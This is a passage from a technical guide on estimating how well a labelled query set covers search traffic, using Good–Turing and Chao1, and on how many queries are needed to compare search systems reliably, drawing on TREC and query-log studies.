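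Chang and colleagues tested several intervals on simulated data. One replaces the numerator of Esty's formula with √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂). It usually contained the true value more often than Esty's interval, sometimes much more often. It is only slightly wider, running from 8.1% to 19.9% in the example. Both intervals shrink to a single point at zero if no type occurs once or twice, as the normal approximation does for a perfect score. Chang and colleagues use an interval based on the Poisson distribution when √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂) is below 2. With 300 queries and no singletons, its upper end is 1.2%. In the example the square root is about 9, so the normal interval is suitable.

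These intervals are approximations. Guarantees that hold for any sample size and any distribution of traffic also exist, but they are much weaker:

- The missing mass exceeds its own expected value by more than ε with probability at most exp(−*n*ε²), by the argument in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012). For 300 queries, the chance of an excess above 10 points is at most 5%.
- The gap between the estimate and the true missing mass is at most about 29 points with 95% confidence, by Bubeck and colleagues' bound. For the example, that allows anything from 0% to 43%.

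The first guarantee is of limited use because the team doesn't know the expected value. The second is too loose to help with a decision, because it has to hold for every possible distribution and its width doesn't depend on the counts *f*₁ and *f*₂. "Roughly 8% to 20%" is a better summary of what the 300 queries show.

The mean squared error of Good–Turing is at most about 0.608/*n*, where *n* is the number of labelled queries. Rajaraman and colleagues derived this figure, and Skorski (2021) proved it in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*. Its square root, a measure of the typical error, is 4.5 points for 300 queries. At that sample size, the worst case is traffic spread evenly over about 352 types. If there are only 50 types, Skorski's formula gives 2.1 points at most. Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below about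 0.25/*n*, whose square root is 2.9 points for 300 queries, so a better formula could reduce the worst-case error by only about a third.

### How many types are missing

An approver may also ask how many query types the sample lacks. The usual tool is the Chao1 estimator, which ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. Types that are certain to occur reveal almost nothing about the missing ones, so Chao1 relies on the rare types. In the version in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, the number of unseen types is at least about

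((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

For 42 singletons and 20 types that occur twice, this gives about 44 unseen types. The bias-corrected version in *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity*, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/(2(*f*₂ + 1)), gives 41 and also works when *f*₂ is zero. The service therefore has at least about 141 to 144 types, and the team has seen 100 of them. If 44 unseen types share the missing 14% of traffic, each accounts for about 0.3% on average, or roughly one search in 300.

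A cruder method, described in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, divides the number of observed types by coverage. That gives 100/0.86, or 116 types, which is below Chao1's lower bound. The method assumes that missing types are as common on average as observed ones, but they are usually much rarer.

Chao1 gives only a lower bound because no formula can recover the number of very rare types from a sample. If another thousand types each received one search in a million, they would together make up 0.1% of traffic and add an average of 0.3 singletons to a sample of 300. About three times in four, the sample would contain none of them, and nothing in the counts would show that they exist. *Saved in translation*, a study of lost medieval literature, uses Chao1 on the grounds that a reliable lower bound is more useful than an inaccurate point estimate. For search,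 missing mass is the better quantity to report, since those thousand types would hardly affect users.

Labelling more queries reduces the missing mass, but how quickly depends on the tail. In one of Zhang and Zhang's examples, the *k*-th most common type has a share proportional to 1/*k*ᵇ. For large samples, the missing mass shrinks in proportion to *n* raised to the power 1/*b* − 1. If *b* is 2, halving the missing mass takes four times as many queries, or 1,200 instead of 300. If *b* is 1.25, it takes 32 times as many, or 9,600. Kalai and Vempala (2024) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that in data with such tails, a constant fraction of items often occurs exactly once even as the dataset grows. An organisation with that kind of traffic can't expect to cover all of it by labelling more queries.

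### When the estimate fails

Good–Turing requires independent random draws from the traffic, so a hand-compiled set can give absurd results. Suppose an analyst writes one query for each of 300 types. Every type occurs once, so the estimated missing mass is 100%, even if those types include nearly all the traffic. If the analyst instead writes two queries for each of 150 types, no type occurs only once and the estimate is 0%, however many types are missing. Removing duplicates from the log before the draw also inflates the estimate, though to a lesser extent than in the first example, because popular queries lose their repeats and more types look rare.

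Drawing queries in groups can also make the estimated missing mass too low. If the team picks 30 users and keeps ten searches from each, someone who searches for the same form three times turns what might have been a singleton into a type with three queries.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how much such grouping can matter. They collected short pieces of instruction that change how a language model performs a task, treated each distinct piece as a type, and used Good–Turing and Chao1 to estimate how many pieces they had not yet found. For HotpotQA, a question-answering test, pooled data from three separate runs gave an estimate of 337 pieces in total, but leaving out one run at a time gave estimates ranging from 159 to 498. When they resampled whole runs, the lower limit for the share of new pieces reached zero. The usual error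 formulas would not have revealed this, because they treat every draw as independent.

Tests on real text suggest that the estimate tends to be too low when its assumptions hold only roughly. *Forking* (2026) counted which words or word pieces followed which contexts in about 50 million tokens of text, then checked how often new continuations appeared in another 49 million. The estimate closely tracked how the rate of new continuations changed with a context's frequency, but it understated the rate itself. Chang and colleagues randomly split the tweets of two celebrities into two halves and used one half to predict how many unseen words the other would contain, but it contained more than predicted. They suggest that some topics come up in one tweet and never again. Searches about a one-day system outage would produce a similar pattern. Chang and colleagues also consider that the normal approximation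 may not hold for these data.

The estimate also applies only to the period of the sample. Suppose 5% of next month's searches are about a new payroll system that nobody searched for last month, and the rest of the traffic keeps the same mix of queries. The missing mass for next month is then 0.95 × 14% + 5%, or 18.3%. No calculation on last month's queries can show this increase.

### Measuring coverage with a log

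An operator with a large search log can measure coverage more directly, for both hand-picked and random sets. The operator assigns each search in the log to a query type, does the same for the labelled queries, and adds up the traffic of every type that has at least one labelled query. The calculation requires no relevance judgments.

With a random sample of a million searches from the log, the random error is tiny. If 14% of them belong to types missing from the labelled set, the standard error is 0.03 points, compared with 2.9 points for the estimate from 300 queries. Mistakes in assigning types then matter far more. A classifier that can only choose among the types in the labelled set will always give 100% coverage, because it assigns every new kind of search to an existing type. It needs an "other" category, and someone should check a sample of the searches assigned to that category and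 to the familiar types. If the classifier wrongly assigns a quarter of the searches from missing types to familiar ones, the missing share will appear to be 10.5% instead of 14%.

One labelled query is weak evidence about a whole type of query, so an operator may count a type as covered only if it has at least *m* labelled queries. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) defines a closely related quantity, the share of use that falls in types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. The paper estimates that about 95% of use in wearable-sensor data falls in types with fewer than five examples, and reports about the same share for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

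Those figures should be read with caution because Pal and colleagues took the traffic shares from the same sample that supplied the counts. A query type with no examples in that sample therefore has a share of zero, so the estimated missing mass is always zero. The log method avoids this by taking the shares from the large log and the counts from the labelled set.

Without a log, an extension of Good–Turing can estimate the share of traffic in types with at least *m* labelled queries, if *m* is small. Chang and colleagues estimate the share of traffic in types that occur exactly *r* times as (*r* + 1) times the number of types that occur *r* + 1 times, divided by *n*. For types that occur once, this is 2 × 20/300, or 13.3%. Adding the missing mass gives 27.3%, so about 73% of traffic belongs to types with at least two labelled queries.

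For privacy reasons, some operators can't keep raw queries and store only compressed counts, in which different queries may share a counter. *Bayesian nonparametric estimation of coverage probabilities and distinct counts from sketched data* (Favaro and Sesia, 2022) presents a way to estimate the missing mass from such counts. The method often gave reasonable results on real data, provided the tail was not too heavy.

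*Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million search requests made by AI agents, checked whether people running well-known benchmarks had dominated the traffic. It compared a million logged queries with the questions in four benchmarks and found that fewer than 0.4% of the queries closely resembled any of those questions. By this measure, the four benchmarks together cover less than 0.4% of that traffic, though the true share may be somewhat higher because an agent can break one question into several searches that look nothing like it.

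### What counts as one type

All these numbers depend on which queries the team treats as the same. Take five searches from the running example: "parental leave", "Parental Leave", "leave for new parents", "how long can a dad take off" and "maternity pay form". There are four common ways to group them:

- By exact string, so that any difference in the typed characters creates a new type.
- By normalised string, after software removes differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation.
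- By embedding cluster. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers.
- By intent category, where a person or model assigns each query to a fixed list such as "pay and leave" or "IT support".

The table shows how the five searches might be grouped and what the 300 queries might give under each definition. The counts are invented.

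| Definition | Types among the five | Singletons among the 300 | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 5 | 219 | 73% |
| Normalised string | 4 | 186 | 62% |
| Embedding cluster | 2 | 42 | 14% |
| Intent category | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The queries, their results and the 85% score are the same in every row. Merging types can only raise coverage, so anyone can get a high figure by using broad categories. Pal and colleagues show the reverse effect by dividing 14 physical activities by sensor angle and then by intensity of movement. The number of observed types rose to 44 and then 78, and a larger share of use fell in types with few examples. A statement such as "the set covers 86% of traffic" therefore means little without the definition of a type.

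The hardest case is one need that people word in many ways. Suppose 30 of the 300 queries ask about parental leave, each worded differently. Counted by exact string, they are 30 singletons and add 10 percentage points to the estimated missing mass, but counted as a single need they add nothing. If the tool matches exact words, these differences matter, because it may find the policy for "parental leave" and fail on "how long can a dad take off". If it handles paraphrases well, counting each wording separately makes the set look much less complete than it is.

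Spangher and colleagues met this problem with their pieces of instruction. They grouped the pieces by word overlap, which is the number of words two pieces share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. When they required an overlap of at least one half to merge pieces, nearly every piece was its own type, and the estimated share of new pieces stayed near 100%. With a threshold of one quarter, the same data gave finite totals, from about 191 pieces for one benchmark to about 550 for another. They warn that grouping by wording separates paraphrases, which inflates the number of singletons, so their curves are upper bounds on novelty. The same applies to a search team that groups queries by string.

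A sensible rule is to group queries that the tool tends to succeed or fail on together. The team can check this with the labels it already has. If the tool answers 85% of queries well, two unrelated queries will have the same outcome about 75% of the time. If two queries of the same type have the same outcome 95% of the time, a label for one helps predict the outcome of the other. If the figure is only 76%, labelling one query shows almost nothing about the rest of the type, though the type may still be a convenient heading for a report.

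Topic alone is often too coarse a measure of coverage. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) sorts questions by topic, intent and expected form of answer. It finds that existing benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users more often want practical knowledge and structured explanations. A benchmark could therefore include every climate topic and still lack most of what people ask about each one.

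A coverage estimate also depends on whether the types are types of query or types of document. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) divided the documents of NFCorpus, a medical test collection, into 326 clusters and assigned each test query to the cluster of its relevant document. A group of 26 clusters held 17.3% of the documents but only 1.1% of the queries. One cluster, on immune cells, had 122 documents and a single query. This method identifies the parts of the collection that the test queries barely cover, and the search systems did worse on such parts. But it measures coverage of documents, and a library may hold many papers that few people look for. Checking whether those clusters matter to users requires a query log.

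### Low coverage doesn't bias the average

When the labelled set is a random sample, the 85% score is an unbiased estimate for all searches, not only for the 86% whose types appear in the set. Every search had the same chance of selection, so the rare types the team drew stand in for the rare types it missed.

Suppose 20 common types of search make up 60% of traffic in equal shares, and 180 rare types make up the other 40%. The tool gives good answers to 95% of searches of the common types and 70% of searches of the rare types, so its true success rate is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70%, or 85%. The table compares three labelled sets.

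| Labelled set | Query coverage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random searches | about 79% | 85% |
| One query for each of the 200 types | 100% | 72.5% |
| One query for each of the 20 common types | 60% | 95% |

Only the random sample has the right expected score, although the second set has perfect coverage. Rare types make up 90% of the queries in the second set but only 40% of the traffic. The team can correct this by weighting each type by its share of the log. The score would then average 85%, provided each chosen query is typical of its type. That is a big assumption for a hand-picked set, because a colleague asked for a parental leave query will probably write "parental leave policy" and not "how long can a dad take off".

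Coverage matters more for the no-failure claim, and the singletons can also be used to estimate failures on types missing from the set. Bubeck and colleagues apply Good–Turing to a chosen subset of types, dangerous events in a power grid. A search team can apply it to the types on which the tool fails. If 12 of the 42 singleton queries failed, an estimated 12/300, or 4%, of traffic is failed searches of types missing from the set. The estimated success rate on missing types is 30/42, or 71%, compared with 87% on the types in the set. These two rates average to the overall 85% when weighted by their shares of traffic, 14% and 86%.

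The 71% is a rough estimate. A Wilson interval for 42 queries runs from about 56% to 83%, and it doesn't account for the missing types differing by chance from the ones that occurred. Still, the estimate is a useful warning that the tool is probably weaker on rare requests, and the team gets it without labelling anything new. It can't show which missing types fail. If all searches for visa letters fail and the sample contains none, that failure is somewhere in the 4%, but the team can't identify it from the sample.

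The operator can use a log to list the largest query types missing from the labelled set, by traffic, and label some queries from each. If visa letters make up 0.8% of searches, ten labelled queries will usually be enough to reveal a complete failure. The team should report those ten separately or weight them by traffic. Adding them to the 300 and taking a plain average would give visa letters 3.2% of the weight, four times their share of searches.

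## Experiments on how many queries a comparison needs

Suppose the team in the running example also runs its 300 queries through the search tool staff use today, which answers 245 of them well. The new tool answered 255 well, a lead of ten queries, or 3.3 percentage points. Whether the team should trust that lead depends more on how often one tool answers a query well and the other doesn't than on the two scores.

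### Wins, losses and ties

Both tools succeed on 235 of the queries and both fail on 35, so they have the same outcome on 270. Of the remaining 30, the new tool alone succeeds on 20 and the other tool alone succeeds on 10.

If the tools were equally good, each of those 30 queries would be equally likely to favour either tool, like a coin toss. Thirty tosses of a fair coin split 20 to 10 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 10% of the time. This is the exact two-sided p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the tools were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this lead of 3.3 points is not significant. If one more query had favoured the leading tool instead of the other, the split would have been 21 to 9 and the difference would have been significant, with a p-value of 0.043.

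This procedure, called the sign test, is paired because both tools answer the same queries. Pairing gives the lead a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 3.0 points for two separate random samples of 300 queries. Separate samples would need about 840 queries for each tool to be as precise. Even with pairing, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −0.2 to 6.9 points. The new tool could be no better than the old one or seven points better, so it would be wrong to report that the test showed no difference.

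Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when there is a true difference of a given size. Suppose the new tool wins 6.7% of all searches and loses 3.3%, as it did in the sample. A fresh set of 300 queries would then give a significant result less than 40% of the time. The team needs about 700 queries to raise the power to 80%, the usual target. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size will usually find. With 300 queries, it is about five percentage points if the tools disagree on a tenth of searches.

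In *Hypothesis Testing with Incomplete Relevance Judgments*, Carterette and Smucker (2007) calculated the power of a one-sided sign test on 50 queries, the usual number in search research. To have about an 80% chance of a significant result, the better system has to win 68% of the queries that are not ties. They checked their calculations by drawing samples from 249 queries on which 110 systems had competed at TREC. For pairs with a true win rate of about 68%, an exact calculation predicted significant results in 75% of samples of 50, and the observed rate was 82%. Results varied so much from sample to sample that Carterette and Smucker advise against drawing strong conclusions from any single test.

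### How the recommended numbers arose

In the 1970s, before most of the evidence for such advice existed, Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen wrote that fewer than 75 queries are of little use, 250 are usually acceptable and 1,000 are sometimes needed (cited in Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson, 2009, *A few good topics*). TREC settled on a standard of only 50 topics, each a test query with a written description of what the user wants.

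In *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, Buckley and Voorhees (2000) found experimental support for a rule of thumb that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and that 50 is better. But they also found that the rule doesn't suit every measure. Precision at 30, the share of the first 30 results that are relevant, had about twice the error rate of average precision. Average precision for a query is the mean of the precision values at the position of each relevant document, with zero for any relevant document the system missed. For precision at ten, which is closer to what web users see, they advised using many more than 50 queries or trusting only very large differences.

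Two years later, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) asked in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error* how often a second set of queries would reverse the result of the first. Guiver and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Draw two random sets of the same size with no query in common.
2. Score every system on both sets.
3. Sort the pairs of systems by the gap between their scores on one set.
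4. For each size of gap, count how often the other set puts the pair in the opposite order.
5. Repeat with thousands of random draws.

The resulting error rates were larger than Voorhees and Buckley had expected. The method requires no assumption about the distribution of scores, but it needs many queries. Fifty queries yield two separate sets of at most 25 each, so the error rates for larger sets were extrapolated. The disagreement rate also overstates how often a single set is wrong, because both sets give noisy results. If each set has an independent 10% chance of picking the wrong system, the two sets will disagree 18% of the time.

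Later estimates were mostly higher. Webber, Moffat and Zobel used power analysis in 2008 and concluded that distinguishing TREC systems reliably takes about 150 queries. In 2009 Voorhees split 100 TREC queries into random halves, counted the conflicts between significant results, and concluded that 50 queries are clearly too few for a measure as unstable as precision at ten. She also advised scepticism about any conclusion from a single test collection, even with a more stable measure.

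### Starting from the difference that matters

None of these numbers is right for every comparison, because a large difference is easier to find than a small one. Tetsuya Sakai's design method therefore starts with the smallest difference worth finding and calculates the number of queries from it. For a paired t test, which is the usual test for graded scores, the calculation is approximately

*n* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂)/Δ)² + *z*₁²/2

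Here Δ is the true average difference between the systems divided by the standard deviation of the per-query differences. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power.

The first term follows from the standard error. The observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, half of all samples would not give a significant result. For 80% of samples to give one, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero. The second term adds about two queries because the team has to estimate the standard deviation from the same data.

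For a difference of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 33.3, so a comparison needs 34 queries to reach 80% power. For a difference of one fifth of a standard deviation, it needs 199. In the running example, the lead is 3.3 points and the per-query differences, each 1, 0 or −1, have a standard deviation of 31 points. Δ is therefore only about 0.11, so the comparison needs about 700 queries.

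To use the method, a team has to know roughly how much the per-query differences vary. In *Fewer Topics?*, Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues estimated this from four TREC collections. For the 2004 Robust collection, detecting a difference of 0.20 in mean average precision takes 22 queries, detecting 0.10 takes 81, and detecting 0.05 takes 315. Each halving of the difference roughly quadruples the number of queries. Comparing all the systems in that collection with one another, instead of just two, raises the number needed to detect a difference of 0.05 from 315 to 1,485.

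### Why the number depends on the measure

Two measures applied to the same results can require very different numbers of queries, because the number depends on how much the per-query differences vary relative to their average. Reciprocal rank, for example, is one divided by the position of the highest-ranked relevant result. If that result moves from first place to second, the query's score falls from 1 to 0.5, regardless of what is below it. Average precision uses all the relevant results, so each one has less influence when there are several.

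Success in the top five ignores order, so a query still counts as a tie if the new tool moves the right page from fifth place to first. Suppose the team scores the same 300 queries with nDCG and finds an average lead of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Δ is then 0.15, and the team needs about 350 queries for 80% power instead of 700.

Average precision is more stable than precision at ten, and Webber and colleagues found that average precision on one set of queries predicted precision at ten on a new set better than precision at ten itself did, according to Guiver and colleagues. That is a good reason to use a stable measure when choosing between two tools. Such a measure isn't necessarily right for every purpose, since a tool could gain on nDCG by reordering results that staff already found easily. The team can choose the tool by nDCG and still report the success rate to whoever approves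 it.

### A test on 896 web queries

Most of this evidence comes from TREC, whose organisers wrote or selected many of the queries. In *A Framework for Determining Necessary Query Set Sizes to Evaluate Web Search* (2005), Jensen, Beitzel and colleagues instead drew 896 queries at random from two days of AOL searches. They sent each query to ten search engines, including Google, Yahoo and MSN, and combined the engines' top ten results into one list, averaging 43 results. Assessors marked about 38,500 results in total as relevant or not, and picked the single best one for each query.

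Jensen and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by drawing random samples, with repetition, from the 896 queries and testing every pair of engines on each sample. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test that gives larger differences more weight and does not assume a normal distribution. With 2,401 samples of 850 queries each, 12% of the significant results for reciprocal rank and 7% of those for average precision were between engines that did not differ significantly over the full 896. They call this a disturbing likelihood of finding a difference that may not exist on other sets of the same size.

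The 12% shows how easily a significance result can change when the p-value is close to 0.05, even with 850 queries. It is not the rate at which a study of 850 new queries would find a false winner, for three reasons. A pair of engines that just misses significance on the full set will often reach it on a random sample. The lack of a significant difference over 896 queries doesn't prove that the engines are equal. And because queries are drawn with repetition, a sample of 850 contains only about 550 distinct ones.

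Jensen and colleagues recommend replacing the single test with the share of samples in which one engine significantly beats another. One engine repeatably beat another by this standard, at a looser significance level of 0.10, even though their average precision was close (0.620 and 0.611). They called a different pair a tie because they judged that no reasonable number of queries would show a repeatable difference.

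Their often-quoted minimum of 650 queries is the number they needed to estimate this share reliably. They started from several random sets of 700 queries and drew samples of 650 from each. If an engine won significantly in at least 98.4% of those samples by average precision, it also won in at least 90% of the samples drawn from all 896 queries. Finding that one engine is better could take far fewer queries if the difference is large.

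### Many queries with few labels each

Labelling 650 queries takes a lot of work if each needs dozens of labels. The Million Query Track, which TREC first ran in 2007, tested whether many queries with few labels each could replace a few queries with many labels each. Its organisers sampled 10,000 queries from a search engine's log and gave them to ten groups, who returned results from 24 systems. Assessors labelled at least 40 documents for each of more than 1,800 queries. For comparison, the organisers had 149 older queries with about 900 labels each.

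With so few labels per query, the organisers had to estimate average precision. *Evaluation Over Thousands of Queries*, by Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues, describes two methods. One selects the documents whose labels would reveal most about the difference between systems. The other samples documents at random with known probabilities and gives more weight to those less likely to be chosen. Both produced rankings similar to the one from the 149 heavily labelled queries. Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.78 for the first method and 0.82 for the second.

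They then worked out how to reach a τ of 0.9 with the ranking from 1,000 queries using the least assessor time. With the first method, this took about 600 queries with 10 labels each, 250 with 20, or 200 with 40. Assessors needed about five minutes to define what a query was asking for and 14 minutes to label 40 documents, so the three options take about 85, 50 and 63 hours. (The paper gives 44 hours for the middle option, but its own formula gives 50.) Labelling more than 20 documents per query saved few queries.

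Carterette and Smucker explain how using more queries can make up for less reliable results on each one. If the labels identify the true winner on a query with probability λ, the number of queries must grow by a factor of 1/(2λ − 1)² to keep the same statistical power. At 68% this factor is 7.7, so 25 fully labelled queries become 192. By their estimate, each of the 192 needs fewer than five labels, compared with an average of 166 for each of the 25, and the total effort falls by 85%. This assumes that adding a query takes no effort. When they counted each new query as equivalent to 20 labels, using 25 fully labelled queries took the least effort in more than half of their trials.

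The following year's track deliberately varied the number of labels from 8 to 128 per query, over 784 queries and 25 systems. Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues concluded in *If I Had a Million Queries* that labelling about 100 queries, with 30 to 60 labels each, was the best use of assessors' time for ranking systems. An average τ of 0.9 took about 9 hours of labelling, but the τ for a particular sample of that size could be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.96. Getting 0.9 with 95% probability took about 15 hours.

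Both tracks also show that it takes fewer queries to rank systems than to measure their scores. The analysts divided the variation in scores into true differences between systems, differences in how hard the queries are, and cases where a query is hard for one system but not another. Difficulty that all systems share affects every score but cancels out when the systems are compared. In the 2007 data, with random sampling of documents, the ranking became stable at 85 queries and the scores at 152. In 2008 the numbers were 102 and 129. An organisation can therefore have enough queries to choose the better of two tools before it has enough to show that the chosen tool meets a threshold score.

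A high τ doesn't guarantee that the best system is ranked first. With 24 systems there are 276 pairs, and a τ of 0.9 leaves about 14 of them in the wrong order. In 2007, the nine best systems on the 149 older queries were within about 0.03 of each other in mean average precision, and each of the three evaluations put a different system first. A team choosing between two good systems faces much the same problem, so it should calculate the statistical power for that pair instead of relying on a number of queries that suits a whole ranking.

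### Choosing a few informative queries

A small set of queries might measure systems as well as a large one if some queries are more informative than others. Guiver and colleagues took the scores of 96 systems on 50 TREC queries and searched for the subsets of queries whose scores best matched those on all 50. The best subset of six queries reached a correlation of 0.95. A random subset needed 22 queries to do as well, and the worst subset needed 41.

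There are about 16 million ways to pick six queries from 50, so some subsets would match the full set well by luck alone. Guiver and colleagues tested for this by choosing subsets using half of the systems and checking them on the other half. The chosen subsets did worse on the held-out systems than on the ones used to choose them, but they almost always beat random subsets. This is some evidence that a subset chosen on known systems also works for new ones, although the two halves included variants of the same systems, so the held-out systems were not entirely new. The researchers then chose subsets from half of the queries and used them to predict scores on the other half. The chosen subsets again beat random ones, though only slightly at larger sizes.

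A subset of queries that ranks two tools correctly can misrank a third. In the running example, the team could keep only the 30 queries on which its two tools disagree, and this subset would put them in the right order with a tenth of the queries. Now suppose a third tool answers 25 of those 30 but fails on 30 of the 235 that both other tools handle, and on all 35 that neither handles. It comes first on the subset, with 25 successes against 20 and 10, but last on all 300 queries, with 230 against 255 and 245. The subset misses the third tool's 30 failures on the easier queries because it excludes every query that both of the first two tools handle.

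Roitero and colleagues repeated the search on larger collections, including 1,153 queries from the 2007 Million Query Track. They confirmed that small subsets can reproduce the full ranking, but these subsets missed many of the significant differences between systems. They also found a subset of 250 queries that ranked 26 systems in roughly the opposite order to the full set, with a τ of −0.68. An algorithm had to search for this subset, and a random sample of 250 would almost never produce such a ranking, but there is no such assurance for a hand-picked set.

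Finding a good subset also requires labels and results for the full set, so the method saves nothing the first time. Guiver and colleagues suggest using such a subset for later experiments that need manual work on each query, then checking the results on the full set. Roitero and colleagues tried to find good subsets by grouping similar queries and taking some from each group, but this was only slightly better than random selection.

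### Why the numbers do not conflict

The recommendations answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other. Buckley and Voorhees asked how many queries a typical experiment needs to be reasonably reliable, while the Million Query Track tested how many are needed for a stable ranking of two dozen very different systems. Webber and colleagues studied statistical power, and Jensen and colleagues studied whether a significant result would repeat.

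The sizes of the differences also vary. Solving Sakai's formula for the difference instead of the number of queries, *n*, puts the numbers on one scale. The table uses a 5% significance level, 80% power and the variance that Roitero and colleagues estimated for the 2004 Robust collection.

| Queries | Origin of the number | Minimum detectable effect in mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Buckley and Voorhees, as a minimum | 0.184 |
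| 50 | Buckley and Voorhees, as better | 0.128 |
| 150 | Webber, Moffat and Zobel | 0.073 |
| 250 | Sparck Jones and van Rijsbergen, as usually acceptable | 0.056 |
| 650 | Jensen and colleagues | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | Sparck Jones and van Rijsbergen, as sometimes needed | 0.028 |

On the 149 older queries in the Million Query Track, systems scored between 0.03 and 0.32, so a difference of 0.18 separates a strong system from a weak one. Twenty-five queries are enough to detect a difference that large, but not to choose between two strong systems.

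For a given gap, the table overstates how many queries are needed to compare similar systems. Its variance estimate assumes that the two systems' scores are unrelated, but two versions of one system tend to succeed and fail on the same queries. Their per-query differences then vary less, so the same number of queries can detect a smaller gap. In the Million Query data, a gap of only 0.011 between two apparently related systems was statistically significant with 149 queries. A team that has changed one setting in its tool may therefore need fewer queries than the table implies, though such a change often has a small effect, which is harder to detect.

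Zobel and colleagues discuss why major search companies use several thousand queries when some recommendations are for only 25 or 200. They assume that the companies have sound statistical reasons, and calculate that even a hundred queries are almost certainly too few to detect a small but reliable improvement. The running example supports their calculation. If two tools disagree on a tenth of searches, detecting a lead of five points takes about 310 queries, two points about 2,000 and one point about 7,800. A company that improves its search engine in many small steps therefore needs thousands of queries, while an office replacing a poor tool with a much better one may need fewer than 300.

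### What resampling cannot show

All the experiments that draw smaller samples from a labelled set treat the full set as the truth. This guarantees that larger samples will agree with it more closely, because they contain more of the same queries. Roitero and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work that used only 50 queries, where a subset of 22 is almost half the full set. Agreement with the full set shows that a smaller set would have given the same answer, but not whether that answer was right.

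Every subsample also has the limits of the query collection it was drawn from. The 896 AOL queries came from one company's users on two days in the early 2000s. The Million Query Track used only queries that had led to at least one click on a US government site, and its assessors chose each query from a list of ten. Carterette and colleagues suspect that the assessors preferred queries with a clear meaning. An additional set of 25 queries gave a different ranking, with a τ of only 0.6 to 0.7 against the others. Carterette and colleagues' best guess is that assessors chose those queries even less randomly, although with so few queries, chance could explain some of the difference.

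A faulty sampling frame can reverse the result of a comparison without making it look less certain. Suppose, as before, that the log stores only searches with a click and so misses a fifth of the traffic. Suppose also that the new tool leads by 3.3 points on the logged searches but trails by 15 points on the others. Its lead over all traffic is then 0.8 × 3.3 − 0.2 × 15, or about −0.4 points, so the old tool is slightly better. However many subsamples the team drew from its 300 queries, the new tool would still appear to be ahead on average.

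## What query logs show, and how invented questions differ from them

A team needs to know roughly what real traffic looks like to judge whether its sampling frame is faulty. Much of the public evidence comes from AOL, which released three months of its users' searches in 2006 and withdrew them after an outcry. The blog post *Popular Queries* (2012) calculates what share of that log the most popular queries make up. The Noisy Channel's *The Long Tail of Search* (2008) gives similar figures from Hitwise, a company that collected data on web searches.

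| Most popular queries | Share of AOL searches, 2006 | Share of Hitwise searches, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 18.5% |
| 100,000 | 34% | not given |
| 1,000,000 | 58% | not given |

The ten most popular AOL queries made up about 3% of searches. The cumulative share grows slowly after that, and the millionth most popular query occurred only five times in three months. In the Hitwise data, the top 500 queries made up 8.9% of searches. So if every exact string counts as its own query type, no set of 300 distinct queries could have covered 9% of the Hitwise searches.

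Many queries are rare, but it is easy to exaggerate their share of searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *Comparing AOL's Search Data to Google's Estimate of Unique Queries* (2007) reports one analyst's finding that 59% of the queries in the AOL log occurred only once and another 17% occurred twice. These must be shares of distinct queries, because the top million queries account for 58% of searches. The log holds about 36 million searches and about 10 million distinct queries, so the queries that occurred once account for roughly 5.9 million searches, or 16% of the total.

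### Many strings, fewer needs

Counting each exact string as a separate query makes search traffic look more varied than people's needs are. The ten most popular AOL queries lead to only five websites, because users looked for Google by typing "google", "google.com" or its full web address. The top thousand also include "goggle", "googel" and "goog".

In *Scale Effects in Web Search*, He, Kannan and colleagues tried to count distinct needs instead of distinct strings, using more than six months of logs from a large search engine. Ignoring punctuation, word endings and word order reduced the number of distinct queries by only 7%. They then grouped web pages that attracted clicks from similar queries and treated each group as one intent. By this measure, about 1.1 billion distinct queries shared about 118 million intents, roughly a tenth as many.

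That tenfold reduction applies to less than a quarter of the log's 4.82 billion distinct queries, because the calculation leaves out the many groups that only one query led to. An auditor who checked a sample of the links between queries and intents accepted only 69% of them. The auditor rejected, for example, a link from a search for Aretha Franklin to pages about another singer, Luther Vandross. Still, a set of queries that covers under 9% of web traffic by exact string may cover much more of it when queries are grouped by need.

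### New and changing queries

According to He and colleagues, Google reported in 2007 that 20–25% of the queries it saw each day had not occurred in the most recent month. Google called this a ballpark estimate, and has since said repeatedly that 15% of daily searches are new to it. If the 2007 figure is a share of searches, even a complete log of last month's queries would contain exact matches for at most about 80% of today's searches, and a sample of 300 from that log would match far fewer.

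Queries that appear only once make up 16% of the AOL log, so by the Good–Turing estimate, about 16% of further searches would be new. The close match with Google's 15% is partly luck, since Google's records are vastly larger than AOL's three months of data.

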